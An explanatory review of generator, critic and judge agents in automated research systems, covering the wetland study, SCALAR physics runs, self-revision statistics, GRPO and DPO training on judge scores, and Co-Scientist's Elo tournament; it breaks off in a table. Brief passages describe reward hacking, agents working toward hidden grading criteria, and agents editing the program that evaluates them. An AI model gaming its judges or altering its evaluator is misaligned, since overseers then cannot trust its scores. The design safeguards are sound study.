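# Generator, critic and judge agents in automated research, and the training of the judges

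## The three roles and what their scores are used for

Automated research systems use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to propose hypotheses, prove theorems, run experiments in code and write papers. Many of these systems split the job among several instances of a model. One instance, the generator, produces the hypothesis, proof or paper. A critic comments on it so that the generator can revise, and a judge issues a score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict. Some papers call the generator an actor, a proposer or a prover, and a judge that checks correctness is usually called a verifier. All of them are called agents when they can take many steps on their own, such as running code or searching the web.

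### A wetland study, from first draft to verdict

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five studies that such a system carried out without research advice from a person. The last, run 018, examined whether comparing satellite embeddings helps to match wetlands with similar water regimes, meaning how long and how often water covers the ground. Satellite embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from satellite data, so that similar places get similar numbers.

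The generator was a coding agent running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. It wrote 17 candidate questions, scored each from 1 to 5 for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and sent its top five to a critic, GPT-6 Astra. The critic returned 21 points, six of them on the wetland question, and the generator adopted 14 of the 21 at least in part. The critique did not change the generator's choice of question, but it changed the comparison so that the study would measure what embeddings add beyond public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. The generator then ran the experiments and wrote a draft, bringing its total working time to almost twelve hours.

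The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received the draft and the records of the run. It re-ran the analysis and reproduced the paper byte for byte. It scored the draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability, 3 for correctness and 2 for clarity, with the verdict "major revision". Its one critical finding concerned the generator's planned control runs, which used shuffled embeddings that should carry no useful information but changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. The generator had also set a rule in advance for qualifying its claim, but did not apply it in the abstract. In the revised paper, the main result became that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

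The draft's numbers were reproducible, but its headline claim was still wrong, and re-running the code would not have revealed the error. It is unclear how much the critic and the judge improved the paper, because nobody reviewed the final version inside the system and Fujimura did not compare the papers before and after each step.

### One model or several, and what each one sees

Fujimura's three roles ran on three different models from two companies, but separate roles don't require separate models. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, built a system that reproduces published figures in computational quantum science. Its planner, executors (the generators here) and critic all use the same base model and differ only in their instructions and the material they receive. Cost can also determine which model fills each role. The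 system in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) uses a mid-sized model to write a new training script in every round and a stronger one as critic. The critic runs only when progress stalls, and then issues a single directive.

The information each role can see probably matters as much as the model that fills it. Fujimura's critic saw the five candidate questions without the generator's scores or ranking, so it could not simply endorse the one ranked highest. In Du and colleagues' system, the critic reads the original paper, the task description and the execution records, but neither the critic nor the executor can see the judge's grading criteria. Otherwise, they could work toward the criteria instead of the task. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* guards against a cruder problem by preventing its agents from editing the program that evaluates them.

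*InsightPro* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, instructs its judge not to repair an idea before scoring it, which shows how a judge's role differs from a critic's. A critic that notices a missing step should suggest one, but if a judge silently adds the step, it scores a different idea from the one the generator proposed.

In practice the roles overlap. The critic in the quantum system returns one of three decisions (pass, local repair, or a new approach), and "pass" is a verdict. Fujimura's judge wrote numbered findings next to its scores, and the generator used those findings to revise the paper. A reader can distinguish criticism from judging by where the output goes, because comments go back to the generator and scores go to the program or person that decides what happens next.

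### Choosing among outputs, and training on scores

A score carries much less information than a comment, but a program can sort by it, set a threshold on it or feed it into a formula. This gives scores two quite different uses.

One is selection while the system runs. The generator produces several outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest score ("best-of-n"). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes a round of such a system as a chain of functions:

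$$H_{t+1} = S(R(C(G(H_t))))$$

Here $H_t$ is the current set of hypotheses. The generator $G$ adds hypotheses, the critic $C$ comments on them, a reviser $R$ rewrites them, and a selector $S$ decides which ones survive into the next round. Google's Co-Scientist uses a similar loop and selects hypotheses by tournament, using Elo ratings, a points system from chess. The underlying model does not change during the run.

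The other use is training, where scores change the model itself. In reinforcement learning the model produces an answer, receives a number called the reward, and undergoes small adjustments that make high-reward answers more likely. When a judge supplies the reward, the new model $f$ is the one that maximises the average of

$$\hat{u}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{f(y \mid x)}{f_t(y \mid x)}$$

as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write it. The first term is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the current model $f_t$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts.

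Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of two training methods that come up repeatedly in the research on judges. It samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. Suppose a judge passes one proof out of four, giving scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing proof counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25, before the method divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four proofs get the same score, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Because GRPO compares answers within the group, it doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward.

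Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a numerical reward. It needs preference pairs: two outputs to the same prompt, one marked better. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{f(y^{+} \mid x)}{f_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f(y^{-} \mid x)}{f_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the better output, $y^{-}$ the worse one, $f_0$ the starting model, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against where the model started.

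Both methods use the judge only to compare answers to the same prompt, so a judge that is equally lenient with every answer does no harm. But a judge that favors long answers can pick the wrong one of the existing outputs during selection, and during training it teaches the generator to write longer answers. The training effect is a mild form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

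### The generation–verification gap

The usual reason for trusting a model's verdict on another model's work, or on its own, is that checking is easier than producing. The generation–verification gap is the degree to which this holds for a given task and a given pair of models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates it with a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?"

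Two formal definitions are in use. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts the gap as positive when a verifier that picks one answer out of $n$ is right more often than a single answer from the generator. Song and colleagues define it for any scoring scheme:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of generator $f$'s outputs. The other term is their average quality after verifier $g$ scores them and a rule $w$ reweights them, for instance by discarding outputs that score below a threshold.

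This number depends heavily on the judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it passes. If a hypothetical generator is right 30% of the time, and its judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%, of the passed answers are correct, and the gap is 36 percentage points. If the judge instead passes 90% of the wrong answers too, it still recognises correct work as often as before, but only 30% of what it passes is correct. The gap is then zero, and having a separate judge helps with neither selection nor training.

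Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. Some of the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every scoring method, although they solved a fair number of problems. When one model checked another, the gap grew with the strength of the verifier and shrank with the strength of the generator. These were 2024 models and the thresholds are out of date, but the pattern between generator and verifier should last, because a strong generator makes fewer mistakes and the ones that remain are harder to spot.

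The evidence since then is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. They consistently classified a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. This is encouraging but a low bar, since a judge that called every step correct would already make the two shares equal. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found smaller models within about 10% of the strongest ones at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, and a set of varied prompts brought one small model level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the frontier models tested in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and skill at proving did not correlate with skill at checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that best-of-n selection assumes this gap, but also cites a case where models were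 better at writing software checks than at telling which checks were correct.

The set-up around the model also seems to matter. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an AI referee called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision.

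Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and producing an answer: factual (recognising a fact versus recalling it), computational (checking a solution versus finding it) and aesthetic (recognising quality versus producing it). A research paper involves all three. Its citations are facts and its proofs are computations, but whether its question was worth asking is closer to taste, and nobody has an objective measure of that to test the judge against. Judges of research can make mistakes even on facts. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

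### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

Some fields can avoid the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and whether a system could pass without establishing the claim. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language, rank first, and a model's own judgment ranks last.

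| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
| Program test | The code behaves as required on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the result is right for the right reason |
| Physical experiment | This sample has this measured property | What the measurement means, and how far it generalises |
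| Model judge | A model rated the work acceptable | Whether the work is correct |

One system often uses checks from several rows. A proof-writing system may use Lean to check the proof and a model to judge the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. Ding and colleagues warn that the stronger check then makes a claim it did not test seem more credible.

The ranking compares checks by how far a pass can be trusted, not by how much of the work they cover. Model judges cover more of the work than the other checks do. In the wetland study, the reproduction check passed, but a model found the flaw by comparing the abstract with the control runs. No program test can decide whether an idea is new or an abstract is fair, so systems that work on open-ended questions have to rely on models for those judgments.

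Writing the standard that a judge applies is itself a generation task. In the quantum project, an agent drafted the grading criteria for each figure. For a figure on the number of measurements needed to train a quantum circuit, the criteria required between 10⁹ and 2 × 10¹⁰ at the greatest circuit depth. Three systems reproduced the reported behaviour with fewer than 5 × 10⁸ measurements, and the judge failed all three. The judge had followed its instructions, but these were false rejections, meaning that it failed correct work. The original paper had left some optimisation settings open, so a different total was legitimate. The revised criteria test how fast the number of measurements grows with depth.

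### Where the arrangement came from

Most of the parts date from 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a single model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, with no training. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has a model write notes on a failed attempt and use them in the next one. In multi-agent debate, proposed by Yilun Du and colleagues, several instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) links its generator, critic and evaluator to these three works, and *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) counts both self-refinement and multi-agent critique among the standard ways to get research ideas out of a model. Model judges were introduced because human grading was expensive and the older automatic metrics, which count words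 shared with a reference text, matched human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested language models as a replacement in 2023 and found that they roughly agreed with people but tended to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own writing.

Those biases are the reason for another role, the meta-judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes it as a model that assesses a judge's evaluation rather than the work itself. The meta-judge's assessments can be used to filter out bad judgments or to train the judge, a practice known as meta-rewarding.

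## What a critic's feedback does to a generator's work

Fujimura's wetland study had no before-and-after scores, so it can't show how much the critic helped. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) built SCALAR, a system that scores the work after every attempt. They ran it 2,700 times on textbook physics problems, varying the models, the generator's instructions and the critic's tone.

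### How SCALAR works

The generator (SCALAR's "Actor") receives a problem and writes a solution. The critic, which can see a reference answer but is told not to reveal it, points out errors. The judge compares the solution with the same reference answer and scores it out of 100, with 50 points for correctness and 10 each for mathematical rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency. To pass, a solution needs at least 80 points in total, at least 40 for correctness, and a final answer equivalent to the reference, so a wrong sign or numerical factor in the final answer fails the solution.

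The run ends when an attempt passes. Otherwise, the generator gets the critic's comments, but not the judge's scores, and tries again. The run also ends after four attempts (five for one of the models), or earlier if the score stops improving.

All three problems come from graduate textbooks. One is to find an explicit formula for the correlation between a quantum field's values at two separated points. Another is to calculate the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. The third, from Polchinski's *String Theory*, is to determine how certain operators behave in a simple two-dimensional theory.

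Niarchos and colleagues gave the generator one of 12 personas, each combining a level of expertise (expert, student or unspecified) with a style of reasoning (meticulous, physical, sceptical or unspecified). The critic had one of five styles: adversarial, strict, pedagogical (asking leading questions), lenient, or a default with no instruction about tone. They ran each of the 60 combinations five times per problem, for a total of 900 runs per generator. The generators were two DeepSeek models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The 70B model was the critic for both DeepSeek generators, while Haiku had a stronger critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

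### What moved the score

The 70B generator's average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last. The 8B generator gained almost as much, 13.3 points, and finished at 76.6. The share of runs that passed varied widely by problem, with the same judge, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, scoring all three generators:

| Problem | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 70B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field correlation | 69.0% | 64.7% | 88.0% |
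| Particle lifetime | 54.3% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| String theory operators | 34.0% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

These pass rates include runs that passed on the first attempt, before the generator received any comments from the critic. On the particle-lifetime problem, a large share of the 70B model's runs passed this way.

Personas made no measurable difference. The 70B model's average scores under the 12 personas all fell between 69.4 and 74.1, a spread no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.99). Telling Haiku it was an expert also had no reliable effect.

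The critic's tone had a detectable effect only on Haiku's scores, which were above average with pedagogical, lenient or default feedback and below average with strict or adversarial feedback (p = 0.0009). Tone had no clear effect on how many of Haiku's runs passed (p = 0.27). For the two DeepSeek generators, the differences between tones were within chance. Harsh criticism was not reliably best for any of the three generators.

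Niarchos and colleagues link the Haiku result to pairing a light generator with a stronger critic. That is plausible, but the 8B DeepSeek model also had a much larger critic and showed no clear effect of tone, so the difference in strength can't be the whole explanation.

### Where runs get stuck

Average gains don't show whether the fourth attempt is still improving on the third. For this, Niarchos and colleagues computed the average change in score from one attempt to the next, given the current score:

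$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,s_{t+1} - s_t \mid s_t \approx s\,]$$

Here $s_t$ is the judge's score for attempt $t$. Where $v(s)$ is positive, another round of criticism usually helps. Where $v(s)$ crosses zero, the next attempt is on average no better than the current one.

On the field-correlation problem, both DeepSeek generators (8B and 70B) kept improving until they reached high scores. On the string theory problem, both got stuck at scores near 63. The 8B model also got stuck near 63 on the particle-lifetime problem, but the 70B model did not.

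The curve could cross zero at 63 even if the critic's comments had no effect. If every revision were simply a fresh attempt with an average score of 63, a run at 50 would gain 13 points on average and a run at 80 would lose 17. SCALAR has no control in which the generator tries again without comments, so it can't rule out this explanation or establish that criticism raises scores to 63 and then stops helping.

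The missing control also affects the main reported gain. A generator that solved a problem on 30% of independent attempts would have a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts without a critic.

### The same solutions under another judge

Niarchos and colleagues kept all the transcripts and had other models score them again. Most results held, including the improvement from first attempt to last, but the pass rates varied more with the scoring model. On the string theory problem, Sonnet passed about 1% of Haiku's runs, while QwQ passed about 31% of the same runs.

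It is unclear which judge was more accurate. Niarchos and colleagues used QwQ as the common judge because its scores broadly agreed with their own reading of selected transcripts. But a run counts as passed if any one of its attempts passes, so a single false acceptance is enough to pass a failed run. If a judge wrongly passed 7% of incorrect attempts, independently of one another, about 30% of runs with five incorrect attempts would pass.

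The comparison between the two DeepSeek generators also depended on the judge. The 70B model was ahead when QwQ did the scoring, but not when the 70B model itself did. I trust SCALAR's before-and-after comparisons more than its pass rates, because a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient shifts both the before and after scores in the same direction.

### What the reference answer contributes

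The main limit of SCALAR is that its critic knows the answer, while a critic of real research has no answer to consult. Niarchos and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is closer to "supervised tutoring" than to discovery.

SCALAR's judge also uses the correct answer to decide when a run stops, which may matter nearly as much. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) recounts a finding by Huang and colleagues that models that revised their own reasoning without outside help often made it worse, and that reported gains frequently came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. In SCALAR, the run ends once a solution passes, so the generator can't make it worse by revising it again.

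In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answer multiple-choice questions on mathematical reasoning and then revise their answers. When the models were told only whether their first answer was right, their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they revised without this hint.

Much of this gain came from leaving correct answers alone. With the hint, the models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, but they were much worse at correcting wrong ones. Each question had four options, so replacing a wrong answer with a random choice from the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%, presumably because they often repeated the original answer or were biased towards a particular wrong alternative.

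### Revising without an answer to consult

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from outside feedback don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. That ability has to be tested without the feedback.

When Tao and colleagues did so, revising was no better than answering again from scratch for four of the five models, and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could detect their errors to some extent, since they changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, but the new answers were not reliably correct. On a more subjective task, guessing a film review's star rating, revision made all five models less accurate. Human annotators who followed the same procedure improved on both tasks.

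Some of the damage came from the prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt reduced the damage on film reviews but did not remove it.

Whether revision pays depends heavily on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

where $a$ is the initial accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of correct answers that it breaks.

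In Zhang's study, two Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but accuracy rose for one and fell for the other. The 8B model started at 17% accuracy on school mathematics problems. It changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had so few correct answers that accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. The 70B model started at 89% on yes/no reading questions and changed only 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. However, that was 159 answers, more than the 122 it corrected, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

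A strong generator therefore needs a very careful critic. If a generator is 89% accurate and revision repairs 35% of its wrong answers, revision lowers accuracy when it breaks more than about 4% of the correct ones. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on the reading questions, and for 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

Zhang also tested five wordings of the request to revise on the reading questions, using 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral wording least. More forceful requests to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. This fits SCALAR's finding that harsh criticism doesn't help. A likely reason is that a model under pressure changes its answer whether or not the answer was wrong.

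### Comments on open-ended work

An answer to a yes/no question can only stay the same or flip. A draft can improve in many small ways, so criticism has more to work with. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran the control that SCALAR lacks. They had an 8B generator revise the same drafts on a writing benchmark, where the drafts averaged 72.33 points, and changed only the feedback it received:

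| Feedback given to the generator | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same generic advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on some other draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120B critic's comments on this draft | +1.49 |
| A trained 8B critic's comments on this draft | +2.78 |

The generator got most of the benefit of the large untrained critic even without a critic. The trained critic helped much more, but only when its comments were about the draft the generator was working on, so the content of the comments must have mattered.

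To train the critic, Kim and colleagues had it write four critiques of each draft and had the generator revise the draft in response to each one. A judge then scored whether each critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The critic learned from these scores through GRPO.

The scores in the table come from a model judge, and judges may share preferences. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare the writing of two generators, one that had learned from the trained critic's revisions and another that had learned from the untrained critic's. People preferred the first generator's writing on 35 of 50 prompts and the second's on 7.

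When Kim and colleagues replaced a small untrained critic with a larger one, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the same generator followed them no more closely and improved its work only slightly more. For one martial-arts story, an 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the generator made most of them. A 32B critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge preferred this critique, but the generator carried out only isolated parts of it. A larger generator given the same critique followed it much more closely.

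This gives some support to the view in SCALAR that the pairing of generator and critic matters more than either one's instructions. A critic for an automated research system should probably ask for changes that the generator can make.

There is less evidence on research ideas. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 7,000 ideas on seven AI topics, under ten arrangements of generators and critics. GPT-4 then compared full proposals from each arrangement with proposals from a baseline in which one model criticised its own ideas once.

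Giving the critic a specialist persona, such as a physicist who works on AI, produced the best result. That arrangement accounted for 55% of the ten top-ranked proposals per topic. Across seven topics, this is about 38 or 39 of the 70 top places, where an even split would give 35, so chance could easily account for the difference. The ideas were also no more varied than the baseline's. Ueda and colleagues write that diverse critics make proposals more feasible, but they report no separate measure of feasibility and no human ratings.

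Repeating the cycle of criticism and revision had a clearer effect on variety. The share of ideas that were not near-duplicates rose from 77% after one round to 86% after four, while GPT-4's preference stayed close to even. Adding more critics in parallel made little difference to variety, and slightly fewer of the proposals reached the top ten.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, report that a team of agents working together to generate, evaluate and refine ideas beat the best earlier method on novelty. The study compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of criticism.

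### One agent with the same budget

Criticism uses tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and using more tokens tends to raise accuracy whatever the model uses them for. A fair test of criticism therefore gives the method it is compared with the same number of tokens.

Mirzaei compared elaborate methods with simple voting, which asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. The tests used small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks, and compared methods at equal token use. No elaborate method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the elaborate method did reliably worse, though that number fell to two under the strictest statistical correction. With the 7B model on competition problems, the self-criticism method Self-Refine scored 66.7% and voting scored 73.0%.

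Mirzaei also separated judging from generating. The model produced eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the most common answer among the eight. On competition problems, the 3B model's choice was right 52.0% of the time and the majority answer 69.3%. For the 7B model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%. The gap was smaller mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When it disagreed, it was still usually wrong.

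Another result shows that an evaluation can credit a method for revisions it never made. Reflexion revises an answer only when the model labels it wrong, and the 1.5B model labeled its first answer correct on every question. Reflexion scored fairly well with little compute because its revision step never ran.

These models are small and well behind the current frontier. Voting also works only when a program can match answers with one another, which rules out research papers because no two are the same. For open-ended work, the more relevant baseline is Kim and colleagues' plain request to improve the draft.

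Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested larger models on questions that require combining several facts. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, including a debate and a team with a designated sceptic, under the same cap on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and benchmarks, the debate 38.8% and the team with the sceptic 38.1%. With 10,000 tokens, all three were between 42% and 43%. Debate scored higher than the single agent in some cases, notably with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark.

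Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team derive from $C$ and pass on. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any.

The inequality is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence beat the single agent. Similar reasoning may favour giving a referee a fresh context, as some proof-writing systems do. The second assumption is that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. A critic that runs code or searches the literature adds outside information,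 as does SCALAR's critic, which has a reference answer.

Other theoretical work supports using teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as the number of successive steps in a task increases. It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about information, context, communication and compute. Mirzaei used questions with short answers that take minutes at most to work out, as did Tran and Kiela, so the advantage of a single agent may not carry over to a project as long as the wetland study.

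## Ranking hypotheses by tournament

Criticism improves one piece of work at a time, but a system that generates many research ideas also has to decide which of them deserve more effort. Google's Co-Scientist, described in a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026, does this with a tournament. A scientist enters a research goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments.

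### The seven agents

All the agents run on Google's Gemini models (Gemini 2.0 in the preprint). They differ in their instructions and in what they receive.

| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The scientist's goal and statistics on the run so far | A plan, and tasks for the other agents |
| Generation | The goal, published literature, feedback from earlier rounds | New hypotheses |
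| Reflection | One hypothesis and related literature | A review of its correctness, quality and novelty |
| Proximity | All the hypotheses | A map of which ones resemble each other |
| Ranking | Two hypotheses and their reviews | The better of the two, which updates both ratings |
| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | New hypotheses that combine, simplify or extend them |
| Meta-review | The reviews and the tournament debates | A summary of recurring criticisms, and the final report |

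Generation and Evolution are both generators, Reflection is the critic, and Ranking is the judge. Reflection first does a quick review, without a web search, to discard hypotheses with obvious flaws, then checks the rest against the literature in a fuller review. In its most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into the assumptions it depends on and checks each one separately. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which accompanied the *Nature* paper, most of the system's computation now goes into verifying hypotheses, including checks against databases of proteins and drug-like molecules.

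In Co-Scientist, evolution adds each revised hypothesis to the pool as a new entry that competes with the original. A bad revision wastes some computation, but the original is still there. This avoids a problem that Zhang measured in strong models, where revision broke more correct answers than it repaired.

The meta-review summarizes criticisms of the hypotheses and does not assess the judge. If Reflection objects in many reviews that the proposed drugs are too toxic, for example, the Meta-review agent writes this down, and the system adds the text to the other agents' prompts in the next round. This lets the system improve during a run without any training, but a mistaken objection can also spread if Reflection makes it often enough.

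The supervisor seems to have changed most between the two versions. In the preprint, it weights each agent and fills a task queue accordingly. Google DeepMind now describes it as a free-form planner that breaks the goal into steps and runs several lines of work in parallel.

### How a match changes the ratings

Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. In Co-Scientist the players are hypotheses, and the Ranking agent decides who wins. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

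$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the match its new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose one is compared with an established hypothesis rated 1400, with $K = 32$, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while the established one drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, to 1192, because its expected score was already low.

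A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, so Co-Scientist doesn't compare them all. It prioritises new and highly rated hypotheses and tends to match similar ones, which it finds using the Proximity agent's map. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison. For pairs near the top, the Ranking agent simulates a debate over several turns before it picks a winner, partly to reduce position bias (favouring a hypothesis because of where it appears in the prompt).

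### Why compare pairs

Separate calls to a model don't reliably score on the same scale, so a 7 out of 10 from one call may not mean the same as a 7 from another. This makes it unreliable to have the judge score each hypothesis and then sort the list, though that would be simpler than a tournament. Co-Scientist instructs its Ranking agent to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because scores from different reviews may not be comparable.

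A judge comparing two hypotheses directly only has to decide which is better, so its general strictness or leniency cancels out, as it does in SCALAR's before-and-after comparisons.

Comparison also reveals differences that a coarse scale hides. Two hypotheses that would both get an 8 may be clearly different side by side, for instance if one needs a mouse study and the other only needs cells in a dish. Comparison probably helps most when the hypotheses are similar, which is a reason to match similar ones. If one is about gene regulation and the other about drug delivery, the judge still has to weigh different kinds of strengths against each other.

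### What a rating cannot show

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would change nothing. In the standard version, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. If every entrant starts at 1200, the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A pool of a hundred false hypotheses still has a top-rated hypothesis, and its rating may be no different from the top rating in a pool with several true ones. For the same reason, a rating of 1500 for one research goal can't be compared with 1500 for another.

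The ratings also reflect the judge's errors. More matches average out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose two hypotheses are equally sound, but the judge prefers the more confidently worded one 76% of the time. Their ratings will settle about 200 points apart, and more matches will only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

The evolution step compounds the judge's biases because it builds on the top-ranked hypotheses. If confident wording wins matches, the next round will start from confidently worded hypotheses. The pool drifts towards whatever the judge ranks highly, even though the generator hasn't been trained to satisfy the judge.

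### Ratings against known answers and experts

In the preprint, Google used the "diamond" set of GPQA, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers in biology, physics and chemistry, to test whether the ratings track correctness. Co-Scientist generated and rated several answers to each question. The researchers then grouped the answers by Elo rating and calculated each group's accuracy. Higher-rated answers tended to be correct more often. Choosing the top-rated answer to every question gave an accuracy of 78.4%.

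This is decent evidence that the ratings carry information, but it is less clear that the tournament produces the accuracy. The preprint compares Co-Scientist with ordinary responses from Gemini 2.0. A majority vote over Co-Scientist's answers would have been a more informative baseline, since voting beat self-selection in Mirzaei's tests. Exam questions also have answers that experts already know, and a judge that can recognise those answers may be unable to tell which of two new hypotheses is correct.

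The preprint also reports that, across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. For 15 goals set by seven biomedical experts, the tournament also included answers from other models and the experts' own best guesses, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook both. But a Gemini-based judge awarded these ratings, and the system had revised its hypotheses with the help of the same kind of judge, while the experts had no such help. The result shows that the system gets better at producing hypotheses that its own judge rates highly, which it would do whether or not the science was improving.

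Human ratings avoid that circularity. Experts assessed the outputs for 11 of the 15 goals and preferred Co-Scientist's to those of the other models. They gave it an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, on scales starting at 1, and its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. The lead is modest, given the 11 goals and an average rank well short of first. These ratings also assess the whole system rather than the tournament. To test the tournament, the experts would have had to compare some of Co-Scientist's high-ranked hypotheses with its low-ranked ones without knowing which were which.

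### Who chose what went into the laboratory

Laboratory results can show that a hypothesis was good, but they are evidence about the tournament only if the tournament, rather than a scientist, picked that hypothesis. In the preprint's three biomedical cases, the choices were divided as follows.

| Case | The system's part | The scientists' part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Proposed and ranked existing drugs | Chose which of them to test | Three of five drugs in one set inhibited leukaemia cells |
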